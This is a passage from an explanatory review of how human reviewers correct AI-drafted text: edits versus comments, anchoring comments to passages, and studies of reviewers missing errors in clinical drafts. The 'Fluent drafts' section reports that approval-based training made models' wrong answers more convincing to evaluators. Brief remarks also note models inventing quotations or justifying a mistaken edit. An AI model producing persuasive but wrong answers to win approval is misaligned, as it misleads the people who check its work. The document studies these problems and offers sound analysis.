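Those models are old, and later work has reused the same edits. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models on an enlarged set of 1,282 edited paragraphs. Each edit provided a preference pair (two texts for one request, with one marked as better) and the writer's scores for the original and edited versions. The best reward model chose the better of two texts 74% of the time on a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons, while general-purpose models of the time did little better than chance. The team then had a model produce several revisions of a draft and ranked them with the reward model. Nine experienced writers agreed with its rankings 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores for the two texts differed by more than one point. Writers evidently share some of their taste, but a system that matches the shared part will still fairly often choose a version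 that a particular writer likes less.

Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes mostly change facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at one Californian health system. Software had drafted the notes from conversations with patients. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 edits, many of which belonged to more than one category.

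| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and related orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. Others added details expected in their specialty, such as which finger was affected and how sensitive it was. They also turned long paragraphs into lists and moved a patient's history under its own heading. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often a draft needed no changes.

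The study by Guo and colleagues also shows the main weakness of edits as feedback: they don't include the reason for the change. Clinicians often changed "due to" to "likely due to". They might have been correcting an overconfident draft, following local custom or avoiding legal risk, and the edited text would look the same in each case. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and no explanations from the clinicians, and they did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. A model trained on these edits might learn to add "likely" everywhere, even where the cause is certain.

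### Correcting one point and letting the model continue

In some newer tools, the reviewer edits the answer directly at the point where it went wrong, and the model rewrites what follows.

In onPanda, a tool from the Chinese AI company StepFun, the correction can be as small as one token. It works like this:

1. The annotator reads until the first token that is wrong.
2. The annotator clicks one of the model's 20 likeliest alternatives, or types a replacement.
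3. The software deletes everything after the correction, and the model continues from there.
4. The annotator reads on and repeats the process until the answer is acceptable.

If the officer corrected the depot figure this way, the model would write the rest of the report again with £2.1 million already in the text. This saves work when a mistake recurs, because someone editing by hand has to find every repetition. But it discards everything after the correction that was already right.

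In the study of 21 image descriptions, this method took an average of 516 seconds and a median of 330, less than half the time of editing by hand. The annotators rated its workload at 3.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for ranking and 6.8 for hand editing. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, chose the method's answers in 66.7% of comparisons with those from the other two methods. Human judges chose them over the hand-edited ones in 54.8% of pairs, which is not far from even. Each method ran on different software, so some of the time saved may be due to a better interface. All three annotators worked for StepFun.

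StepFun has since used the tool in about 132,000 annotation sessions. In the answers that annotators accepted, the model wrote 97.0% of the tokens, annotators picked 2.1% from the list, and they typed only 0.9%. The text stays close to what the model would have written, which developers generally want in training examples. But Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on these corrections works better, and they warn that the method loses its advantage when errors are frequent. The accepted image answers were also short, averaging about 210 tokens, while the bus report would have roughly 1,600.

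Annotators don't always agree on where an answer first goes wrong. When four of them corrected the same 21 answers, two annotators chose the same place 31% of the time, and places within four tokens of each other 44% of the time. Picking places at random would give an exact match only 0.2% of the time, so they did share some judgement. When two chose the same token, they made the same replacement 69% of the time. An omission is harder to correct, because no token is wrong. The officer would have to choose a place for the winter risk, type the first few words of a sentence about it, and hope that the model continued sensibly.

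Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, apply a similar idea to a model's reasoning, meaning the steps it writes out on the way to an answer. A person edits the faulty step as if in a document with tracked changes, and software compares the two versions. The software then prepares the text for the model in several stages:

- It trims filler phrases from the steps before the edit and masks the numbers in them.
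- It marks the edited steps for emphasis.
- It removes the steps after the edit, apart from any headings, because they may depend on the mistake.
- A second model condenses the result, and the first model tries the original question again with these corrected steps.

The removal and masking are there because a model that sees its old reasoning tends to repeat the old mistake.

The model was tested on 20,000 hard science and mathematics questions, with a program that had access to worked solutions making the corrections in place of a human. The model answered 54.2% correctly at the first attempt. After one round of correction, it had answered 65.2% correctly when the corrections came as chat messages and 74.9% when they came as edits. After up to four rounds, the figures were 80.4% for messages and 86.7% for edits. Editing also used about 40% fewer tokens. Zhou and colleagues compared the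 program with students on 200 difficult problems that the model had initially failed. After four rounds, the model had solved 172 with the students' corrections and 150 with the program's, so the program was probably a slightly worse corrector than a capable person.

These results don't show that an edit is better than a comment with the same content, because the system does much more than pass on the edit. When the researchers left out the trimming, masking and removal, the rate of successful corrections fell by 23.3%. Leaving out the condensing step reduced it by 17.6%, and replacing the editable answer with three rounds of chat history reduced it by 10.9%. Comments might also work better if the software removed the old reasoning first. Exam questions suit the method unusually well, because a mistake in one step often makes all the later steps wrong, whereas the timetable section of a bus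 report may be fine even if the depot figure is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model may follow a mistaken edit and invent a justification for it. If the officer misread the attachment and typed £2.7 million, the model might build a whole budget around that number.

### When to comment and when to edit

Comments take little effort, because the reviewer describes a change once and the model does the rewriting, including in places the reviewer hasn't thought of. A comment can also include a reason. An edit specifies the change exactly, so no one can misread it. None of these studies had the same people correct the same long reports in both ways, so the evidence for choosing between comments and edits is indirect.

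A direct edit suits a local factual error like the depot figure. It takes a few seconds and ensures that the correct number is in the text. But it changes only one place, so if the report gives a total cost based on £1.2 million, that total no longer matches the officer's corrected figure. The safest approach is probably to edit the figure and add a comment asking the model to update everything that depends on it.

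For a structural fault such as the overlong opening, a comment is usually better than a direct edit. The officer could easily delete most of the 300 words, but would then have to move the recommendation to the front and repair any later sentence that refers to the missing history. Writing "Start with the recommendation and cut the history to two sentences" takes much less time. The risk of misreading also matters less, because many different openings would satisfy the councillors. The same applies to the winter risk, provided the officer supplies the length of the longest route.

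**A matter of taste.** Suppose the report calls the new buses "a bold leap into tomorrow" and the officer finds this embarrassing. A comment such as "less flowery" doesn't specify how plain the sentence should be. The three writers who all disliked the riddle fixed it in three different ways, so a model's fix could easily be one the officer would also reject. Editing the sentence settles its wording. If the report has thirty more like it, the officer could edit two or three and ask the model to treat the rest the same way. The 2024 models improved prose by following writers' examples, although the writers' own edits were better. The officer should still give a reason, because the edits alone don't show whether the officer objects to metaphors in general or only to cheerful ones about buses.

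## Attaching comments to passages and sending them to the model

A model can follow a comment such as "cut this to two sentences" only if it can identify the passage "this" refers to. Review software therefore stores each comment with an anchor, the information that ties it to a particular place in the text. The anchor has to keep working when the text changes, since a reviewer may rewrite one paragraph while comments on others are still pending.

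### Ways to record a place

If the officer selects "£1.2 million" in the ninth paragraph of the report, the software can record its location as a line number, a pair of character positions or a quotation.

Line numbers work well for code, where the line breaks are part of the file. In ordinary prose the breaks move with the width of the window, so a paragraph number is the nearest equivalent. Character positions are more precise. If 3,400 characters come before the 12-character figure, its positions are 3,400 to 3,412. According to Apache's *API reference* for annotation software, a quotation can match several places, while a pair of positions matches at most one.

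Software can tell copies of a phrase apart by storing the phrase with a few words from either side. The *Web Annotation Data Model*, a specification from W3C, the main standards body for the web, includes anchors of this kind. Udell (2021), in *notes for an annotation sdk*, shows one from Hypothesis, a tool for commenting on web pages. For the selected phrase "illustrative examples", Hypothesis stored the phrase, the words before it ("This domain is for use in") and those after it ("in documents. You may use this").

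The three kinds of anchor fail in different circumstances.

| What happens to the report | Paragraph number | Character positions | Quotation with surrounding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer cuts the opening from three paragraphs to one | Two paragraphs too far down | About 1,500 characters too far on | Correct |
| "£1.2 million" also appears in the cost summary | Correct | Correct | Correct if the surrounding words differ |
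| Someone rewords the depot sentence | Correct | May cover the wrong words | No exact match |
| Someone deletes the depot paragraph | Wrong paragraph | Wrong words | No match |

If a 300-word opening of about 1,800 characters is cut to two sentences of perhaps 300 characters, everything after it moves up by roughly 1,500 characters.

A position almost always matches some text, even if it is the wrong text. After the cut, the comment about the depot could end up on a sentence about the timetable without warning. When a quotation matches nothing, the software can at least detect the problem.

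The surrounding words are not always enough to identify which copy the reviewer meant. In a discussion of the W3C standard, aphillips (2016) gave the example of someone marking "against" in "Rage, rage against the dying of the light". Dylan Thomas's poem repeats the whole line, so the words on either side are the same each time. Reports also repeat text, such as when a conclusion reuses a sentence from the summary. One remedy is to combine two anchors, as in a W3C example that first identifies a paragraph and then looks for the quotation inside it.

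### Finding the place again after an edit

Hypothesis tries several methods in turn. Hypothesis' *Fuzzy Anchoring* describes one that can cope with changes to both the wording and the structure of a page:

1. Near the old starting position, the software looks for text that resembles the stored words before the passage.
2. Near the expected end, it looks for text that resembles the stored words after the passage.
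3. It compares whatever lies between them with the stored quotation, and accepts the match if the difference is small enough.

If this fails, the software searches for the quotation without relying on its surroundings. So if someone changed the depot cost to "£1.3 million", the comment would probably stay in place, because the surrounding words would still match and only one character of the quotation would differ. A stricter limit on how much the text may differ attaches fewer comments to the wrong passage, but loses more comments that a person could easily have placed.

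When someone deletes a passage that has a comment attached, no search can find the passage again, and the comment becomes what Hypothesis' *Showing Orphaned Annotations* calls an "orphan". Orphans in a revised AI draft are worth checking, because the model may have removed the passage to address the comment, or for some other reason without addressing it.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Word add-in that lets a language model comment on a person's draft. If the marked word or phrase occurs more than once, the add-in widens the quotation to the whole sentence, then the paragraph, then the section, until the text is unique. It also checks that each passage the model quotes is in the document and discards the comment if it isn't, because models sometimes invent quotations.

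### What the model receives

For two comments on the bus report, the software might send the model the original request, the cost estimates, the full draft and this package:

```
Document: Electric bus report, draft 1
Task: Revise the report to deal with both comments.
      Return the whole report, then list each change.

COMMENT 1
Quoted passage:   "£1.2 million"
Words before:     "Rewiring the depot costs "
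Words after:      " and would take eight months"
Position:         paragraph 9, characters 3400-3412
Kind of request:  correct a fact
Remark:           The attached estimate is £2.1 million.
                  Update any total that includes this cost.
Must not change:  the other cost estimates

COMMENT 2
Quoted passage:   "The new buses will keep to the current timetable."
Position:         paragraph 12, characters 4710-4759
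Kind of request:  add missing information after this sentence
Remark:           Say whether the buses can finish the longest
                  route, 140 miles a day, in freezing weather.
Must not change:  the timetable itself
```

The passage in the second comment only shows where the new text should go. The package omits the surrounding words because the sentence occurs only once.

A quoted passage shows where the fault is, but the model may have to change more than that passage. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), an annotator could mark one imprecise word and leave the model free to revise the whole clause. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) separates the changes a request names from those that become necessary elsewhere, such as updating the report's total cost once the depot figure is corrected. The remark in the first comment is a request for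 both kinds of change.

### Testing anchored comments on models

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared anchored comments with a plain list of the same requests. Seven models corrected 36 flawed programs in R, a language for statistics, 13 times with each form of feedback. The programs ranged from under ten lines to more than 1,000, and each needed two to five changes. One item in the plain list read "Compute group means of y by g (mean, not median)". The anchored version gave the line number, quoted the faulty line and added "This should report group MEANS, not medians."

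With anchored comments, four of the five smaller, open-weight models got everything right more often, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 made every correction with either form, but on programs of over 100 lines, anchored comments made its answers 34% shorter and its edits 20% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 74% shorter and its edits 46% cheaper. On shorter programs, anchoring made Opus's edits 14% more expensive, because the package was longer and the fault was easy to find without it.

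Most of the benefit seems to come from the quotation. In a follow-up on the 18 longer programs, Lamberti added only the quoted line to the plain list, and two models' success rates rose by 50 and 24 points. Adding only the line number had no clear effect. The programs had no printed line numbers, so a model would have had to count the lines. A reference such as "paragraph 9" may be equally unhelpful in a long report.

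Wrong anchors made most models fail far more often. Lamberti moved each line number and quotation about five lines down but left the remark, which named the right code, unchanged. Success fell from 94% to zero for one small model, from 100% to 32% for another and from 46% to zero for a third. Sonnet's success rate fell by about 60 percentage points. Opus still got everything right, but its answers were nearly five times as long. Software should therefore check that each quotation still matches the draft before sending the comment, and a comment with no anchor is probably safer than one with a doubtful anchor.

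Lamberti developed FileMark, the tool that produced the anchored comments. The programs were also artificial and repetitive. Of the 110 faults confined to one line, 78 had a similar-looking line elsewhere in the file, which makes a plain list harder to follow than it would be in most prose. A bus report probably has only one passage about rewiring the depot, so quoting it is likely to help less. The packages had no field for the kind of request or for what must stay the same, so the experiment didn't test whether those fields help.

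Lamberti estimates that a reviewer takes about five seconds to select the passage for each comment, based on standard timings for typing and mouse movements.

### Anchored comments against a chat window

Lou and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, in which the model attaches comments to passages and a person revises the text. They gave 22 university students four sample essays of average quality from an American college admissions test. The students revised two with a chat window and two with anchored comments, spending up to eight minutes on each. With each interface, they worked on the grammar and style of one essay and the structure and argument of the other.

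| Measure | Chat | Anchored comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words pasted at a time, grammar and style | 199 | 35 |
| Words pasted at a time, structure and argument | 186 | 69 |
| Share of essay changed, grammar and style | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 51.8 | 80.7 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 41.4 | 73.0 |

When the students worked on structure and argument, the share of the essay they changed did not differ clearly between the two interfaces. With anchored comments, they felt more in control and more like the main contributor to the revision. One student said of the chat window, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." Lou and colleagues regard the extra effort as a sign of useful engagement. They describe the revisions as comparable in quality but report no quality scores, so it is unclear whether the effort produced better essays.

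Much of this doesn't apply when an officer comments and a model revises. The students' sense of ownership and their effort came from doing the revising themselves, and the large pastes came from accepting text that the model had already rewritten. A model, too, may make narrower changes when a comment points to a passage, but this experiment didn't test that. The method of finding repeated phrases still applies, because the problem is the same whoever wrote the comment.

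### Batches, threads and views of changes

Orca's *Annotate AI Diff* describes a full cycle of comment and revision for coding agents. The developer opens a diff, which marks the lines an agent has added or removed, and comments on particular lines. Orca combines the comments into one message and sends it to the agent. The comments stay attached after the revision so that the developer can check each fix. Clicking "Resolve" closes a thread, and unresolved comments go into the next batch.

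Orca claims that agents "swing back and forth" when comments arrive one at a time and that batches work much better, but the documentation reports no test of this. Batching could help because the officer's request to cut the opening affects where the recommendation goes, and a model that has all the comments can plan for both. The software also doesn't have to find every remaining passage again after each small revision. But sending a single comment first can reveal a misunderstanding before the officer has written nine more. Lamberti always sent all the comments on a program together, so that experiment doesn't show whether batching works better. Google's Antigravity falls between the two approaches because its agents can take in comments while they work.

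A thread keeps the discussion of one passage together. AnchoredAI sends the model the passage, the whole current document and the earlier messages in that thread, so a writer can change a sentence and then ask "Is this version better?" But something agreed in one thread may be missing from another. If the officer explains in a thread on one paragraph that councillors dislike jargon, the model may not have that explanation when it revises the next paragraph. Lou and colleagues turned off threaded replies for their experiment, so they have no results on this feature.

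Resolved marks help the officer keep track of a long review. The officer closes each thread rather than the model, so a mark means that someone has checked the fix, not just that the model attempted one.

A view of changes saves the officer from rereading the whole report, but it can draw attention away from errors in unchanged text. If the model corrects the depot figure but doesn't update the total, the view will show the correct change from £1.2 million to £2.1 million and won't flag the total, which is now wrong. The view is also less useful if the model rephrases every sentence, since almost the entire report will appear as new. Orca's documentation reports no test of whether its view helps developers catch mistakes.

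### Reviewing the plan first

Some tools, including Antigravity, let people comment on a plan before the model does the main work. A plan for the bus report might be ten headings with a line under each, which the officer could read in under a minute. The officer might notice the missing winter risk more easily there than in 1,200 words of fluent prose, and adding a heading at that stage takes almost no work.

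The wrong depot figure and the unsupported claim about maintenance would probably not appear until the report was written, so the officer would still have to review the finished report after approving a plan. Approving the plan might even make people less careful later, if they assume that a report that follows it must be sound. None of the experiments described here tested plan review, so the case for it rests on this kind of reasoning.

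### Comments beside the text or within it

*Embedding User Comments into Long-Form Reading* (Chen, Han and Zhong, 2025) tested where comments should appear on the screen. In the study, 24 students read four long Chinese articles, each with ten prepared comments in one of four layouts, and then answered questions about the articles and comments.

| Where the comments appear | Scrolling actions | Ease of finding comments, out of 7 | Students who preferred it |
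|---|---|---|---|
| In a list after the article | 36.5 | 3.50 | 6 |
| Directly after the sentence | 8.1 | 5.58 | 7 |
| In a separate block between lines of text | 6.6 | 4.92 | 4 |
| In a side panel, after a click on a marker | 8.3 | 4.50 | 7 |

All three layouts that tied comments to passages greatly reduced scrolling, but the students did not finish reliably faster or answer more questions correctly. They could consult the article for most of the questions and got nearly all of those right, so their accuracy had little room to improve.

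Students who liked comments after the sentence valued having no extra clicks, while one who preferred the side panel said that visible comments drew attention even when unwanted. Students also rated the side panel highest for physical effort because they had to open the comments. An officer may want colleagues' comments hidden when first reading a draft and next to the text when checking the revision, which a switch between layouts would allow.

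These students read other people's comments but did not write any or check whether a revision had addressed them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how easy comments are to reach than about whether their placement improves correction.

### Categories and free text

Product designers face a related choice when they ask the public for feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with eBay in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, eight of which had no way to give feedback on those features. They also had 24 eBay employees evaluate a selection of feedback tools and 13 eBay users try a prototype.

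The prototype offered a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, followed by optional details. For a thumbs-down, users could choose from eight preset problems and write in a text box. Most users liked the presets, and several thought the company was more likely to act on feedback that had both a category and a written explanation. The category would help staff sort the feedback, and the text would supply the detail. Sorting matters less when a model is revising a report, but a category such as "shorten" or "add" can still make a brief comment less ambiguous.

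The form's wording caused several misunderstandings. Some users took the label "Do you have any other feedback?" to mean that the text box was only for problems not on the list. Most didn't realise, or weren't sure, that they could choose more than one category. Several found "Not what I was looking for" too vague and were more interested in specific options such as "Left out important info". The officer could use that category for the missing winter risk, and seeing it in a list might prompt them to think about omissions.

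People also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single piece of generated content, some users thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rated that content, and others thought they rated the whole feature. Selecting a passage removes much of this ambiguity.

The prototype let users withdraw feedback for six seconds after sending it, but many overlooked the link for doing so. A short delay may matter more in a tool like Antigravity, where an agent can immediately start acting on a mistaken comment.

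Frik and colleagues designed the prototype to send feedback to a product team. It didn't revise anything, and the users responded to imagined problems with shopping features. The study can help identify confusing forms, but it can't show which form leads to a better revision.

### Comments that go to other people

Many review tools pass comments to colleagues or annotators before anyone changes the model. *Inline Comments on Observation I/O* (Blume, 2026) announced such a feature for Langfuse, a tool developers use to inspect step-by-step records of what an AI system did, called traces. Developers can select text in a system's inputs, outputs or metadata, attach a comment and assign it to a colleague. If the error in the bus report's maintenance claim began in the model's notes, a developer could mark both the faulty note and the sentence in the report. The announcement includes no test of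 the feature.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) examines how feedback reached annotators over about a year. The annotators wrote conversations with an AI system that answers from retrieved documents, and they checked the documents and corrected the answers. Seven worked at IBM and could message or meet the researchers directly. Another 40 worked for an outside company, whose representative relayed every question and reply.

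In a pilot, both groups' conversations were too easy for the system. The IBM annotators corrected an average of 1.5 answers per conversation and the outside group 1.1. After the researchers explained what they wanted, the figures rose to 7.0 and 3.0, partly because the conversations became longer. In a later review, 87% of the IBM group's conversations passed, compared with 69% of the outside group's. The IBM annotators took 60–75 minutes per conversation, compared with 30–45 for the outside group.

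Direct contact may have helped, but the groups also differed in other ways. The IBM annotators generally had more experience and earned an hourly wage, while the outside annotators earned money only for accepted conversations. IBM annotators also did the review, so they judged their own group's work as well as the other's.

Rosenthal and colleagues recommend attaching comments to specific conversation turns so that the next person can see what to fix. They also suggest that automatic hints can make up for some of the in-person feedback that outside annotators don't get. Their survey gives mixed support for this. When asked how much quality would suffer without the hints, the IBM annotators gave an average of 4.29 out of 5, but the outside annotators, who had the most to gain, gave only 2.88.

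*What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) recommends that teams building their own review tools show each output in its natural form, so that an email looks like an email, and collapse less important details. It also suggests adding a progress counter and keyboard shortcuts, and showing reviewers the outputs flagged by automatic checks first. This advice is based on experience and isn't backed by test results. Starting with flagged outputs makes sense for finding faults, but it would distort an estimate of how often a system fails, since reviewers would see an unusually bad sample. The page also advises against building all of these features into one tool, because each should be worth the work of maintaining it.

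## How often reviewers find the errors

Reviewers have to find an error before they can comment on it. The council officer might skip the paragraph on the depot, read it and see nothing wrong with "£1.2 million", or notice the mistake but deal with it badly, for example by correcting the figure but not the total that includes it. An officer who skips the paragraph needs more time or a reason to look, while one who reads it without noticing the error needs something to compare the figure with, such as the attached estimate.

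Most studies record only whether an error survived the review, not why, though the details sometimes suggest a reason. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, examined 217 hospital notes that physicians had dictated. When a word was unintelligible, a transcriptionist left a row of question marks for the physician to replace. In 16 of the notes the question marks were still there after the physician had signed, and three of the missing words were clinically significant. A row of question marks is hard to overlook, so some of these physicians had probably not read the note. By contrast, Kocmi and colleagues' translation annotators often seem to have noticed garbled words without marking them.

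### Physicians checking AI-drafted replies

Biro and colleagues tested reviewers directly in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI, and asked them to edit the replies and "send" them. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
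- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty AI drafts. The average physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each one. Only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35–45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

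Unedited drafts don't explain all the misses. If at least 65% of the physicians missed each error and at most 45% sent that draft untouched, then at least 20% changed something and still left the error in. They may have been tidying the wording, or tried to fix the error and failed. Physicians who sent a draft unedited may also have read it carefully and agreed with it.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the bad ones harder to catch, because people tend to pay less attention when most of what they check is fine.

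The experiment was small, and all the physicians worked in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. With 20 participants, 13 misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 43% to 82%. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians had no memory of them and nobody would come to harm. In real life, some people would check more carefully, but others would be busier and check less. Every message came with a draft, so it is unclear how many physicians would have missed the blood clot when writing the reply themselves.

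### Where review removed most of the errors

Human review looks much better in the notes that Zhou, Blackley and colleagues examined, which physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software turned the recordings into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed the result. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it.

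| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 7.8% | 21 |

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. But most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%. The physicians then removed about half of the remaining errors. That is better than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, who fixed roughly a third, but the difference is far smaller than the overall fall suggests.

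The second study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), tested a language model at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, took an hour's break, and then did the same cases again by editing the model's drafts. An audit of the drafts found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in. This result is encouraging, but it is based on only one error.

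These reviewers may have done better than Biro and colleagues' physicians partly because they had something to check the text against. The transcriptionists had the recording, the dictating physicians knew what they had meant to say, and the physicians in Seoul had written up the same patients earlier that day.

The speech recognition errors were also easier to see because they were often obvious nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial high resolution anoscopy". Errors that made some sense could still survive, and one signed note listed a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". A language model's mistakes are usually more like this second kind.

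Reviewers' expectations probably mattered too. Of the software transcripts, 96.3% contained at least one error, so transcriptionists could expect to find something to fix, and fixing it was their whole job. In Biro and colleagues' study, most of the drafts that physicians reviewed had no serious errors. The studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference matters.

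Even people who are looking only for errors miss some. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues had two annotators independently mark the errors in 33 of the notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors only one annotator found were minor, but about a fifth involved clinical information.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. A person may accept something false because the system produced it, like the officer who leaves in the unsupported claim about maintenance costs. They may also overlook a problem because it wasn't in the system's output, like the officer who never thinks about winter.

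People may defer to a system because they miss the signs of an error or because they think the system knows better. A liking for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. When corrections took more effort, participants may have noticed errors and let them pass, or they may have looked less hard because finding an error would have meant more work.

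Some people are too distrustful and avoid automated advice after seeing it fail, even when it is better than the alternative. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how 577 American adults respond to AI mistakes. The participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

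The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, from the tool's best record to its worst. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. That value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their own ability may have lowered all the bids. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use a tool, not how carefully people check its work. But if reviewers react similarly, finding several mistakes in the first half of a report may not make them suspicious enough of the second half.

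Proposed remedies include making reviewers more accountable, helping them form accurate expectations of the system, and running "reliance drills" that test whether staff depend on it too much. People's early experience with a system also strongly influences how they use it later. Reviewers' skills may also decline. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it.

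### Fluent drafts

Readers often take good writing as a sign of good thinking, but a language model can write well about something it has got wrong. Training may make this worse. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that training models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to evaluators who had limited time. Training on approval rewards answers for seeming right whenever evaluators can't tell whether they are right.

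*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 297 people with a background in computer science edited abstracts of research papers. Some received the published abstracts and others received versions written by GPT-4o. Participants could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted their edited version.

When participants weren't told who had written the abstracts, they changed an average of 245 characters in the AI ones and 310 in the human ones. They rated the AI abstracts as slightly more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68), and people who found a text more readable edited it less. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more heavily, perhaps because their experience made them less swayed by fluent prose.

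Telling participants that a text came from AI made no statistically significant difference to how much they edited it. They changed 211 characters on average. An "AI-generated" label alone is therefore unlikely to make people check carefully.

The trial by Hazra and colleagues shows that people make fewer changes to text they find easy to read. That habit could leave a wrong figure in place, but the researchers didn't plant errors for participants to find. Fewer changes also don't necessarily mean worse editing. When the source was hidden, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, which is no real difference.

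### Missing information

Omissions are hard to find because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. A wrong depot figure can look odd or contradict the attachment, but a report that never mentions winter can be correct in every sentence. The reply about the sick child in Biro and colleagues' experiment was similar. It would have been reasonable advice for a stomach virus, and a reader could see the problem only by thinking of diabetic ketoacidosis, which five of the 20 physicians did.

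In one of the dictated notes, a physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped the term for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The prescription still looked normal, but it no longer limited the drug to times when the patient needed it. Across all the notes, missing words made up 34.7% of the errors in the software transcripts and 40.5% of those in the signed versions, so reviewers were slightly worse at restoring missing words than at fixing other errors.

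Song and colleagues found six omissions in the 50 drafts they audited. Of the 36 notes physicians had written by hand for those cases, 21 left out the same item. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing details weren't very important. But it also shows a limit of review, because a physician who wouldn't have included a detail is unlikely to notice its absence from someone else's draft. The audit didn't count how often physicians restored the missing items when editing.

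O'Kane and colleagues report that AI note-taking systems leave things out more often than they make things up. They cite omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences and inventions in 1.47% of note sentences. However, 44% of the inventions were classed as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.6 major errors of each kind per 100 sentences, although the two rates count different sentences. A reviewer who looks only for false statements could therefore miss a large share of the serious errors. Human-written notes aren't a safe standard either, since clinicians left out more than AI did when researchers compared them directly.

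### The work of editing a draft

Checking and correcting a draft can take more effort than the draft saves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated this effort for replies to patients at an American hospital. They compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages:

1. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences.
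2. A judge model looks for matching content in the AI draft.
3. Any sentence without a match counts as something the clinician would have to add.
4. Anything left over in the draft counts as something to delete.

For one test set of 300 real patient messages, the researchers paid clinicians to write careful replies. Three small models, given minimal instructions, produced drafts in which just 7% of the content matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts contained 26% of what the clinician had written. They did better on general themes such as reassurance or medical planning, covering 74% of those in the clinicians' replies, but were poor at asking patients for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a draft that told a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that her acid reflux drug might require changes to her diet, whereas the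 physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

Training the models on 144,000 earlier conversations raised the share of the draft that matched the clinician's reply from 7% to 15%, but lowered the share of the reply that the draft covered from 26% to 16%. Clinicians would have had less to delete but more to write. Dartmouth says adapting the models to clinicians' writing styles could reduce editing by 26%.

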